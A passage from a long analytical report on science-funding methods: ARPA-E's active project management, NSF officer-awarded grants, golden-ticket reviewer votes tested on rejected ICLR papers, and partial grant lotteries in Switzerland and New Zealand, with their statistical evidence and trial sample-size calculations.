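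Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. They found that directors changed timelines more than anything else and responded more to poor results than to strong ones. A funder that wanted to start many projects and then expand the best, as in the model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, would need to respond to strong results as readily as to poor ones.

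Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management limits the losses from a risky portfolio. Directors may have recognized weak projects and cut them, but the cuts may also have done damage, since a team that planned for three years may have little to show if it has to stop after two. As with the refused proposals, nobody knows what these projects would have achieved without the cuts.

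Frequent changes of director did not seem to harm projects. About 70% of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no relation between a change and early termination or a poor final rating. Projects that changed director were somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application. This is reassuring because ARPA-E relies on short terms, although the ratings may not reflect some of the knowledge lost when a director leaves.

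### When to stop and when to wait

HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review, a larger share than ARPA-E ended early, even though HHMI promises to tolerate early failure and ARPA-E has the power to end weak projects. The two differ mainly in timing, since HHMI usually waited about five years to review an appointment, while ARPA-E reviews each team every three months.

Which approach is better depends first on how well early results predict success. Suppose a funder starts 100 projects that each cost $1 million a year for three years, and 10 of them will eventually succeed. Funding all of them to the end costs $300 million, or $30 million per success. Now suppose a test after one year passes all 10 good projects and 30 of the bad ones. If the funder stops the other 60, it spends $180 million and still gets 10 successes, at $18 million each.

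If the test is no better than a coin toss, it passes 5 of the good projects and 45 of the bad ones. The funder then spends $200 million on 5 successes, or $40 million each, which is worse than never stopping any project. Stopping early makes sense for a battery project if a year's work shows whether the chemistry can approach the target. It makes less sense for research like that of the HHMI investigators, who published about as many papers as the control group for the first three years.

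ARPA-E's directors, like DARPA's managers, set the targets and select the approaches, so a team that fears termination cannot simply switch to an easy project. HHMI lets scientists make those choices, and a quick review would give them less reason to choose anything difficult. The National Academies committee discussed Manso's argument and suggested that ARPA-E combines exploration with the development of known technologies, but it did not test whether the threat of termination made applicants more cautious.

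A project's reviewer has to distinguish a bad idea from a good one that is taking longer than expected. ARPA-E hires technical experts who talk to the teams at least once a quarter and can revise targets that prove unrealistic. A funder without such experts would have to judge teams by whether they met their original milestones, which penalizes the teams that set the hardest ones. That funder would probably be safer with a long commitment and one serious review at the end.

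### Start-ups that won and start-ups that lost

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. They compared the 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, with firms funded by the Energy Department's office for efficiency and renewable energy, and with other young companies in the same fields.

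The firms ARPA-E chose already looked stronger than the rejected applicants. Of the chosen firms, 56% had filed a patent and 56% had raised venture capital, compared with 38% and 18% of the rejected firms. The researchers adjusted for earlier patents and investment, firm age, and technology, and repeated the analysis on 238 firms matched on similar characteristics.

| Result after 2010 | ARPA-E firms compared with similar firms | Rejected applicants compared with similar firms |
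|---|---|---|
| Patents filed through 2014 | About twice as many | No significant difference |
| Venture capital through 2017 | No significant difference | About a tenth as much |
| Acquisition or stock market listing | No significant difference | Less likely |
| Survival through 2019 | No significant difference | Less likely |

The patent result is fairly strong for such a small group. The 95% range for the matched firms is 1.5 to 3.2 times as many patents. Rejected applicants did not patent more than other firms, so the difference is not merely due to inventive companies applying to ARPA-E. Firms with grants from the other Energy Department office had no advantage either, which suggests that public money alone does not explain the difference. *Startups supported by ARPA-E were more innovative than others* (2020), a short summary of this work, also reports that ARPA-E funding led to more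 patents than funding for similar projects at other Energy Department offices, with no loss of scientific publications.

Program directors may still have picked the firms that were about to patent the most. They may also have encouraged firms to patent, since ARPA-E counts patents among its achievements. In that case, some of the additional patents would reflect a greater willingness to file rather than more invention.

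ARPA-E firms had better business results than rejected applicants, but no better than similar companies that had not applied. One possible explanation is that ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, and the award lets them catch up. Another is that directors rejected the companies with the poorest prospects.

The gap between winners and losers seems too large for the award alone to explain. The matched estimates imply that ARPA-E firms raised almost 18 times as much venture capital as rejected applicants, while the average ARPA-E award was only about $2.3 million. The rejected group was also unusual, because it came from an opt-in list that ARPA-E published to help promising applicants find other support. Companies that already had investors waiting had less reason to join the list.

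The study included only 25 funded firms, so it could easily have missed a business benefit. Its estimate for venture capital is compatible with anything from 30% less than similar firms to five times as much. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that ARPA-E had not fully solved the problem of the "valley of death", the period when a technology works in the laboratory but cannot yet attract the money to reach the market.

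### The National Academies' verdict

In a favorable 2017 assessment, a National Academies committee found clear signs of progress at ARPA-E but considered it too early for the agency to have met its goals. The committee credited ARPA-E's independence, its program directors' authority and its active management, and recommended keeping all three. It also asked the agency to record what it learned from every project, including those it terminated, as Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reported.

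The assessment does not independently confirm Goldstein and Kearney's findings, because both were consultants to the committee and their analysis of the agency's records supplied most of its numbers on how directors chose and managed projects. The committee also wrote of "strong and consistent evidence" that the chosen projects could do at least as well as those that ARPA-E would have selected with less discretion. The records cannot support that comparison, because they contain no results for the proposals that directors rejected.

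ARPA-E recruits program directors mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 whom the committee studied were men. The committee could not tell whether this imbalance reflected the pool of qualified candidates or a weakness in recruitment. The question matters more at an agency where one program director's judgment can outweigh a panel's.

ARPA-E also has less freedom than DARPA to support a technology for decades. As of 2017, it set aside the full cost of each project in the first year because Congress might give it no money the next year. President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate the agency or cut its budget, according to E&amp;E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*.

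That article describes a newer National Academies review, which again strongly endorsed ARPA-E. Since 2009 the agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. These led to at least 173 companies, which have raised another $15.2 billion from private investors. This fundraising shows that investors found some of the technologies promising, but the total has no comparison group, and a handful of companies may account for most of it.

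## Letting one reviewer or officer overrule the panel

A funder can add discretion more cheaply than ARPA-E does by keeping its review panel and letting one person, either a staff officer or a reviewer, overrule it in a few cases. Officers have had this power for longer than reviewers, but have mostly been reluctant to use it.

### Grants that officers could make alone

From 1990 to 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, ran a program called Small Grants for Exploratory Research. An officer could award up to $200,000 for up to two years without outside review. A scientist normally discussed an idea with the officer before sending a proposal of a few pages. If a panel had rejected a scientist's regular proposal, an officer could also suggest this route and fund the promising part of the proposal. In 2005 NSF approved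 76% of proposals to the program, more than three times its rate for reviewed ones, because the early discussions with officers had usually settled whether an idea was suitable.

NSF hired SRI International, a nonprofit research company, to evaluate the program. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, report that NSF made 4,972 of these grants for $284 million, or less than $60,000 each on average. The evaluators interviewed 20 NSF program managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied, and traced citations to their papers. They concluded that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results. One grant supported early work on detecting DNA with tiny pores in a membrane, which became the basis of a new sequencing method. Another went to a scientist who suspected that gene activity in the brain shaped honeybees' behavior, at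 a time when the honeybee seemed a hopeless subject for genomics.

The 10% figure is hard to interpret. The evaluation had no control group, and it found many of its successes by relying on grantees' and officers' accounts, which it then checked against citations and other documents. Wagner and Alexander had expected about 1% of grants to have spectacular results. They take the higher rate as a sign that officers were still too cautious, since a program that takes real risks should succeed less often. But the rate could also be high because "transformative" was defined generously or because officers had good judgment.

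Some of the other survey answers are easier to use. A quarter of the grantees said an extremely important reason for seeking the grant was that a panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted views. Two-thirds had based a regular proposal on their results or planned to, and 73% of those known to have submitted one had won a grant. Grantees with poor results had less reason to apply, but the small grants evidently helped many scientists get the early evidence that panels want. Several of the greatest successes came from mid-career scientists changing direction, which NIH panels seem to penalize at renewal.

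NSF allowed its officers to spend 5% of its budget this way, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. NSF later replaced the grants with two programs, EAGER for early-stage ideas and RAPID for urgent work, but officers remained reluctant. A 2014 article in *Science*, cited by Good Science Project, reported that NSF's spending on EAGER was only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted because many officers were uncomfortable without outside reviewers. In 2021, officers made fewer EAGER awards than in any year since 2010. However, RAPID awards rose sharply in 2020, when Congress wanted a quick response to Covid-19.

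Good Science Project's explanation is that NSF officers take a personal risk if they skip peer review but never get into trouble for asking for it. It wants the agency's leaders to tell officers that they are expected to use their authority, and has also proposed hiring managers whose only job would be to make small, fast grants. ARPA-E's experience fits this explanation, because its directors were hired to use their own judgment and often did. Nobody knows whether NSF's grants would have been as good if officers had made eight times as many, since they may have saved the power for their best ideas.

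Officers can also be worse judges than the panel. NIH officials have sometimes funded postdoctoral fellowship applicants out of score order. Researchers who examined these decisions found that peer review was better than the officials' discretion at identifying applicants who would stay engaged in science. Staying in science is a reasonable test of a fellowship meant to start careers, but it is weak evidence of whether an officer can recognize a risky project worth funding.

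### One decisive vote per reviewer

A golden ticket gives the override to a reviewer instead of an officer. The best-established example is the Villum Experiment, which a private Danish foundation has run since 2017 for unconventional ideas in science and engineering. Three reviewers score each proposal for originality, potential impact and fit with the program. The reviewers don't see applicants' names, and each has one "decisive vote" per round (Villum Fonden, 2025). They all come from abroad and may not discuss the proposals with one another (Villum Fonden, 2024). The review sheet reserves the vote for a "truly extraordinary" application and requires a written comment (Villum Fonden, 2022).

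The foundation ranks the proposals by score, taking the decisive votes into account, and checks the leading applicants' CVs before its board decides. Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) says the foundation "strives to grant" every proposal that receives a decisive vote, but does not guarantee funding.

In 2025 the foundation received 1,207 expressions of interest, too many for its reviewers, so it drew 350 at random and invited full proposals from those applicants. It funded 52 projects (Svennevig, 2025, *Villum Experiment Grants Awarded to Two NAT Researchers*). If all 350 applicants sent proposals, each of the panel's 21 reviewers read about 50. The decisive votes could account for up to 21 of the 52 grants, but probably accounted for fewer, since reviewers may choose proposals that would have won anyway.

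These reviewers never meet, so the ticket corrects only for the averaging of scores. It might do more at a funder whose panels hold discussions, because an enthusiast who failed to persuade the others could still use it. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the standing of novel proposals fell only after the panel had met.

Research on the Villum Experiment has focused on grant recipients. For one study, researchers interviewed 24 recipients about their experience of the grant, according to Aarhus University. Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceived risk, according to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026). Such studies can show whether scientists felt free to propose ideas they would have kept from other funders, but not whether projects funded on one reviewer's decisive vote did better than those that scores alone would have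 selected. Making proposals anonymous may also have encouraged risk-taking as much as the golden ticket did.

### A test on rejected machine-learning papers

Golden tickets make sense only if one enthusiastic reviewer's high score contains information that the average score doesn't. Wang tested this on 10,625 submissions that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Rejected grant proposals seldom leave a record of both scores and later outcomes, but ICLR publishes each reviewer's score even for rejected papers, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere and collect citations.

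Wang supposed that ICLR could accept 10% more papers each year, 686 in total, and filled the extra places from the rejected submissions under different rules. Wang measured success mainly by a paper's citation percentile among all submissions from the same year, counting citations over two years. Three invented submissions, with scores of (6, 6, 5), (8, 4, 3) and (7, 7, 1), show how the rules differ.

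| Rule | What it ranks first | Its choice among the three | Percentile points above a lottery (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | The highest average score | 6, 6, 5 | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest score | The best single score | 8, 4, 3 | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Score variance | The most disagreement | 7, 7, 1 | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Minority support | The largest gap between the best and second-best scores | 8, 4, 3 | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

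Minority support is the rule that imitates a golden ticket. Before ranking the gaps, Wang removed the part of each gap that was predictable from the panel mean and the number of reviewers. The lottery drew from every rejected submission, but funders that use lotteries generally exclude weak proposals first.

Papers chosen by panel mean ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those chosen by minority support, with a 95% range of 4.35 to 11.09. Minority support did about as well as the lottery. Its 90% range lay within five points of the lottery's result, and Wang counted two rules as equivalent within that margin. However, Wang chose the margin after seeing preliminary results, and the two rules do not count as equivalent under a three-point margin or with only 5% more places. The panel mean's advantage is more secure because it appeared in every period Wang examined at the 10% budget.

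A high top score was nearly as good a guide as a high average, largely because papers with one tend to have the other. After adjustment for the average, the top score no longer gave a clear advantage. This is a reason for caution about the ARPA-E directors' preference for proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer. Wang also compared pairs of papers with identical averages, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold. Across the 698 pairs with citation data, the difference was 0.17 points. This is a weak test of unusual support, because 62% of all rejected submissions had at least one such reviewer.

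Choosing by variance did not clearly beat the lottery, but it did three points better than choosing by minority support. One possible reason is that variance is also high for papers that most reviewers liked and one disliked, such as the submission with scores of 7, 7 and 1.

Wang had no citation record for 30% of the rejected submissions. Less than 4% were missing in each year through 2021, but between 39% and 45% were missing in each of the last three years. Papers without a record may still have been cited. Wang looked more closely at 150 submissions that could not be matched to a later paper and found a possible match for 107, but could not confirm those matches.

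Under three different assumptions about the missing records, the panel mean was 5 to 10 points ahead of the lottery and minority support was slightly behind it. Without any assumptions, minority support could be anywhere from 31 points worse than the lottery to 30 points better. But when Wang used only the conferences through 2022, for which 86% of the records were available, the panel mean's lead over minority support grew to 11 points, so missing records are unlikely to have created that lead.

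### What a reviewer with a real ticket may know

The ICLR reviewers had no tickets, so Wang had to infer their enthusiasm from their scores. A Villum reviewer has to choose one proposal out of dozens, while an ICLR reviewer can give high scores to several papers. ICLR also gives reviewers a new alias for every paper, so Wang could not tell whether an 8 came from a strict reviewer or from someone who gives most papers an 8. Some reviewers may have changed their scores during discussion, and the data would not show a lone supporter who gave in.

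A reviewer may also have reasons that a score does not express. Suppose a reviewer thinks a proposal has a 5% chance of working but would transform the field if it did. The reviewer might give it a middling score, because it will probably fail, and still spend the ticket on it. No rule based on scores would select that proposal. ICLR reviewers also judge finished papers, while grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet.

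An average of percentiles also gives little weight to the few extraordinary results that supporters of golden tickets hope for. If nine papers land at the 40th percentile and the tenth is the most cited of its year, the group averages about 46, which is lower than the average for ten papers at the 50th percentile.

Wang's study is therefore good evidence against funding proposals automatically because one score stands out, and much weaker evidence against letting reviewers choose. It does set a standard for golden tickets, which should do at least as well as spending the same money on the next proposals down the list of average scores. Continuing down the list may work quite well. Wang describes an NIH institute that used extra money from a federal stimulus law to fund 165 R01s that had missed its funding line. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants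 that had met the line.

NSF may soon test golden tickets directly. Its technology directorate described one in 2023, and the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials across NSF, according to Wang. The proposal does not include an evaluation of the results. In September 2026 NSF also announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how research is done and funded).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has worked with NSF on testing new funding methods, wants every major US science agency to have a metascience unit with the power to require trials. It suggests, for example, that NIH could choose at random which panels use golden tickets, then track the novelty and impact of the projects they fund. Each ticket changes only one award, so such a trial would need many panels to detect a difference. To learn whether tickets are better than a lower funding line,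 the agency would also have to let the other panels fund the same number of extra proposals, taking the next ones on their lists.

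## How grant lotteries work and the New Zealand trial

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder then picks winners from among them at random. Unlike a golden ticket, a lottery doesn't depend on one reviewer recognizing a promising proposal that the rest of the panel has missed.

In *The Lancet* in 1998, D. S. Greenberg proposed that funders "sanctify chance as the determining factor" and look back after a few years at the science that resulted, according to Stafford (2025) in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*. The Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to try a partial lottery in 2013. Its Explorer Grants later allowed a randomized comparison of scientists who won funding with those who didn't.

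### Where the draw comes

The simplest grant lottery gives all acceptable proposals equal odds, so reviewers only have to decide whether each proposal is acceptable. A funder that trusts its reviewers to recognize the best work can instead fund the top group directly and hold a draw for the other acceptable proposals. A more cautious funder can limit the draw to proposals close to the funding line, where scores barely differ.

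The draw can also come before review, to decide who may submit a proposal. According to *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, the main advantage of this design is that applicants who lose the draw don't waste time writing a proposal. The Villum Experiment used this design in 2025.

These designs differ greatly in how much they leave to chance. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants and reviewers consider the best 50 acceptable. The table shows the chance of funding for the proposals that reviewers would rank 3rd, 22nd and 45th.

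| Design | 3rd | 22nd | 45th |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draw | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw among all 50 acceptable proposals | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Direct funding for the best 10, draw among the other 40 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Direct funding for the best 15, draw among the next 10 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Draw of 50 applicants before review, then funding in rank order | 50% | 50% | About 9% |

A lottery among all acceptable proposals gives the one ranked 45th a real chance of funding, but the one ranked 3rd will probably lose. Limiting the lottery to proposals near the funding cutoff guarantees funding for the best ones but leaves the 45th with no chance.

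### Noise, wasted effort and unusual ideas

The microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall based their case for lotteries on how often reviewers disagree. Near the funding line, a proposal's success already depends partly on who happens to review it. They therefore called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random", a remark quoted by Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. One benefit of a real draw is that it cannot favor an applicant's sex, race or age. Funders that use lotteries most often give fairness as their reason, according to Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024) in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*

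The draw removes bias only from the last step. Reviewers still decide which proposals enter it, and as CoARA points out, a lottery does not help people who never apply. A lottery can also save less work than funders hope. Panels no longer need to argue over close calls, but reviewers still have to read every proposal.

A draw also discards whatever information the scores contain, and how much is lost depends on how wide a range of proposals enters it. NIH scores hardly distinguished the merely good grants from one another, so a draw among such proposals would lose little. A draw among all acceptable proposals could also miss the outstanding ones that panels do recognize. Fang and Casadevall's argument therefore supports the narrower draw much better than the wider one.

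In 2019, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modeled grant competitions as contests and argued that a lottery could reduce the effort scientists waste on competing. A simplified example, which is not their model, shows the logic. Ten equally able scientists compete for one grant, which each values at 100 days of work. Each scientist's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If *n* scientists compete for a grant worth *V* days, each does best to spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² days, which here is 9. Together they spend 90 days on a grant worth 100, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the funder instead awards the grant by random draw half the time, effort matters half as much, so each scientist spends 4.5 days. The group saves 45 days, and each scientist's chance of winning stays the same.

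In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) asked 126 New Zealand applicants whether knowing about the draw had affected how long they spent on their applications. Three-quarters said it had made no difference, and only 16% said they had spent less time. The median applicant spent about ten days on a six-page form. Several applicants explained that they still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. An Australian study cited by Liu and colleagues similarly found that shorter forms did not reduce the time people spent on applications.

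Some of the time spent on proposals may not be wasted. According to Social Science Space's *simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (2018), researchers studying a Swiss funding program found that preparing a proposal raised scientists' output whether or not they won. Scientists who apply may differ from those who don't, but if the finding is right, a contest model that counts all the effort as a loss exaggerates the benefit of a lottery. A draw before review would save the most time, but applicants who lost it would miss any benefit from working out their ideas.

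The philosopher Shahar Avin has argued that randomness protects unconventional work. Reviewers may rank a strange idea low even when they accept that it could succeed, and in a draw its rank doesn't matter. But an Explorer Grant proposal only enters the draw if two of its three reviewers approve it, so a proposal that only one reviewer supports is excluded. A golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer put a proposal through, could save it. Such proposals are fairly common. Wang found that in four sections of a Swiss competition, 22% of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding boundary.

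A lottery also doesn't favor risky work. If one in ten proposals in the draw is risky, about one in ten winners will be. Whether a lottery leads a funder to take more risks depends on how wide a range of proposals reviewers let into the draw and whether scientists respond by proposing bolder research.

### The Swiss National Science Foundation's method

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, limits its lottery to proposals near the funding line. It first used the lottery for fellowships that send young researchers abroad for two years. Two referees score each application from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), and the foundation sorts them into those to fund, those to reject and those to discuss. The whole panel then scores the group to be discussed.

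The foundation could simply average these scores, but a proposal might fall below the line because it happened to get strict reviewers, or because of a difference too small to mean anything. Heyard and colleagues, several of whom worked at the foundation, developed a method that takes both problems into account:

1. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of four parts: the average score of all proposals, the quality of this proposal, the leniency or strictness of this reviewer, and random error. A low score from a reviewer who gives everyone low scores therefore counts for less.
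2. The model estimates the range of qualities that each proposal could plausibly have, given the scores. From these it calculates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others.
3. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the other proposals is at least as good. If B has a 20% chance of being better than A, and C has a 10% chance, A's expected rank among the three is 1.3.
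4. The model also gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks, which has a 50% chance of containing its true rank.
5. If the foundation can afford *x* grants, it puts a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the *x*th-best proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line and rejects those whose whole range is worse. The others enter a draw for the remaining grants.

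In a hypothetical competition with six proposals and three grants, the line is at 3.3, the expected rank of the third-best proposal.

| Proposal | Expected rank | Range of plausible ranks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1 to 2 | Fund |
| B | 2.2 | 2 to 3 | Fund |
| C | 3.3 | 3 to 4 | Draw |
| D | 3.7 | 3 to 5 | Draw |
| E | 4.8 | 4 to 6 | Reject |
| F | 5.6 | 5 to 6 | Reject |

C and D compete for the last grant, and each has an even chance. An ordinary ranking would have given it to C.

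The result depends on how wide the ranges are. Scientists more commonly report 95% ranges, which are wider. With these, B's range might be 1 to 4 and E's 3 to 6, so four proposals would compete for two grants. Heyard and colleagues call their use of 50% ranges "a political choice, to ensure small random selection groups", because lotteries are controversial. The size of a Swiss draw therefore depends on both how uncertain the scores are and how much randomness the foundation thinks people will accept.

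Heyard and colleagues tried the method on fellowship applications from February 2020. Five panels had discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32 of them. The medicine panel had 14 proposals and money for 7. Under the method, the panel would have funded five, rejected five and held a draw for two grants among the other four. The science and engineering panel also needed a draw for two grants among four proposals. The other three panels had a clear gap at the funding line and needed no draw. Chance would have decided 4 of the 32 fellowships.

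They also simulated 500 competitions in which they knew the true ranking of 50 proposals. Rankings based on simple averages were typically off by about 2.1 places, and those from the recommended version of their method by about 1.9. This modest improvement supports the Swiss ranking method, which a funder could adopt without a lottery.

### When a weaker proposal wins

A draw among all acceptable proposals can fund one that is clearly worse than another it rejects. If ten proposals meet the minimum score of 4 and compete for four grants, each has a 40% chance of winning. If reviewers gave one of them scores between 5.5 and 6 and another scores between 4 and 4.5, there is a 27% chance that the weaker one wins and the stronger one loses.

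Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that neither funders nor applicants should accept a lottery that gives much better proposals the same chance as the others. In Liu and colleagues' survey of New Zealand applicants, ten suggested that if funders extended lotteries to other grants, they should fund outstanding applications directly. A panel that only votes yes or no can't identify those applications, because it doesn't record which acceptable proposals are much better than the others.

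The Swiss method avoids this problem because the range of every proposal in the draw includes the funding line, so any two ranges overlap. But Goldberg and colleagues question why the Swiss need a draw. The expected value of a draw is an average of the values of its possible results, so it can't be higher than the value of the best one. A funder that believes the Swiss model should therefore give the last grant to C, which is probably better than D. The foundation may still prefer a draw because it is fairer or avoids long arguments, but it can't expect the draw to pick better proposals.

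Goldberg and colleagues think a draw makes sense when a funder doesn't trust any model enough to assign probabilities. If two proposals have overlapping ranges and the funder can afford only one, a rule of always choosing the first will always be wrong if the second is better. A coin toss gives the funder an even chance of picking the better proposal, whichever it is.

Their 2025 method, called MERIT, extends this reasoning to many proposals. It uses only which ranges overlap to determine the possible rankings, then sets each proposal's chance of funding so that as many of the truly best proposals as possible are funded under the least favorable ranking. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose range lies entirely above the first one's range. In tests on past review scores, MERIT did better than the Swiss rule in the worst case, as it was designed to do, and about as well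 on average in simulations based on the Swiss model. For 353 Swiss project grant proposals, MERIT would have funded 28.3% directly and put 3.4% into a draw, compared with 28.0% and 3.7% under the Swiss rule.

Another weakness is that a tiny change in a score can move a proposal into or out of the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found that, in real data from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences, changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. Fang and Casadevall wanted a lottery partly because small differences between scores mean so little, but in these designs such differences can still greatly affect a proposal's chances.

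The 2026 repair, called the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes a proposal's chance of funding rise steadily with its score. The funder multiplies every score by a fixed number, then raises or lowers all the results by the same amount. A result below 0 means no chance, and a result above 1 means certain funding. The funder chooses the amount so that the final chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants and four proposals scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, doubling the scores and subtracting 0.6 gives chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. A smaller multiplier makes the chances more equal, and a larger one makes the lottery more like an ordinary ranking.

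This makes a weaker proposal less likely to beat a stronger one, but it can still happen. In the example, the proposal scored 0.4 beats the one scored 0.7 a fifth of the time. A funder that wants to rule this out when the difference is clear would have to add a condition like MERIT's. Goldberg and colleagues tested both methods only on existing scores and simulated data, which cannot show whether either method would lead to better research.

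### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand created Explorer Grants for ideas that might transform a field but lack the supporting data the council expects in its other programs. Each grant pays NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years, and the program accounted for about 2% of the council's annual spending when Liu and colleagues described it.

Three reviewers read each anonymous application and vote on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable. If at least two vote yes, the application enters the draw. The council gives each application in the draw a random number in an Excel spreadsheet and funds them from the lowest number upwards until the money runs out.

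Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications. Reviewers rejected 308 of them, or 78%, which left 86 for the draw. Of these, 56 won and 30 lost. Reviewers therefore did most of the selecting. In 2016 and 2018, the council had enough money for every application the reviewers approved, so there was effectively no draw.

Of the applicants who answered the survey, 63% thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other grants, 40% favored a lottery and 37% opposed it. Many said their support depended on the panel first narrowing the field to proposals of similar merit. In another survey, cited by Wang, scientists generally rejected purely random funding but accepted a draw after peer review.

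Applicants' own results affected their opinions of the lottery. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of the winners found it acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panels had rejected. Winners were more likely to answer the survey (61% compared with 24%), so the overall figures probably overstate support. Only five people who had lost the draw replied, and three of them found the lottery acceptable. The council ran the survey itself, which may have made some applicants reluctant to criticize it, although their answers were anonymous.

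### The randomized comparison

Because the council drew the winners at random, the scientists who won and those who lost should have been similar on average before the draw. This removes the selection effect that makes studies of HHMI investigators hard to interpret. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared the later work of 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years.

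Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% range of 0.67 to 1.39. The data are compatible with the grant reducing publications by a third, raising them by 39%, or having no effect. Winners' citation rate was 1.06 times that of losers, with a range of 0.79 to 1.43, which also includes no effect. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study an "important proof-of-concept", according to HERC, a health economics center at Oxford that took part in the study.

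The trial measured how an Explorer Grant affects scientists whom reviewers have already approved. Both groups had passed the same panel and entered the same draw, and the only planned difference was that one group received money. The trial therefore did not test whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. To test that, a funder would have to randomly assign applications to one method or the other, then compare the projects that each method funded.

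A real benefit from the money would be hard to detect because the grants were small and short, and losers could apply again or find other funding. Less than four years is also a short time to judge research meant to transform a field, since unusual papers often take longer to be noticed. A grant could also allow a much riskier project without changing a scientist's publication rate.

### How many grants a trial would need

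The small sample is most limiting when looking for hits. Suppose 5% of ordinary grants lead to a hit, and a better funding method would double that to 10%. If the New Zealand researchers had been split evenly between the two methods, the ordinary grants would produce about two hits on average and the better method about four. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

A standard formula gives the number of grants needed in each group:

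*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 grants in each group. New Zealand funded 56 Explorer Grants in seven years. At that pace, funding 430 would take more than 50 years. If the better method raised the hit rate to only 7.5%, each group would need nearly 1,500 grants.

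Stafford and colleagues examined whether a trial of grant lotteries would be feasible, using the example of a large British program that funds evaluations of medical treatments. The trial would randomly assign applications that were neither clearly fundable nor clearly unfundable to a lottery or to the usual committee. The researchers would then estimate how much each set of funded projects benefited patients, based on the number of people treated and the healthy years of life they gained.

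They assumed that the lottery would improve this result by 0.4 standard deviations, which they consider a moderate effect, and wanted a 90% chance of detecting it. This would take 132 funded projects in each group, fewer than the 430 above because the outcome is a measured quantity instead of a rare event and the assumed effect is fairly large. If one application in five succeeds, each group needs 660 applications. With four panels supplying 180 suitable applications a year, the funder would take 7.3 years to award the grants. The benefits to patients might take another ten years to appear, so the results would arrive in about year 17.

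The trial itself might cost only about £1 million, since the funder would have awarded the grants anyway. The main obstacles are the time and the number of awards a trial needs, and Stafford and colleagues recommend that several funders run such trials together.

A funder can learn about other effects of a lottery much sooner, because a study of who applies, how bold their proposals are or how much work reviewers do doesn't have to wait for the research. Such a study also has many more observations than a study of what the grants achieve. In Stafford and colleagues' illustration, a competition with 100 applications might involve 300 applicants and 400 reviews but only 10 awards. Some questions don't require a real draw. If a panel chose 10 projects from 100 that it considered fundable, researchers can calculate how often a random draw would have chosen more women, more young scientists or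 a wider range of institutions than the panel did.

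## What lotteries changed in Austria, Britain and Germany

The New Zealand trial compared scientists who won a draw with scientists who lost it. A funder considering a lottery also needs to know how it would affect who applies, which projects get money, how much work the competition takes and what the research produces. Funders in Austria, Britain and Germany have introduced draws and collected some evidence on these questions. Most changed other rules at the same time, so it is often hard to tell which effects came from the draw.

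The most detailed evidence comes from 1000 Ideas, which the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched in 2019 to fund unconventional, early-stage research. It is also the only one of these schemes where evaluators tried to measure risk.

### How 1000 Ideas chooses projects

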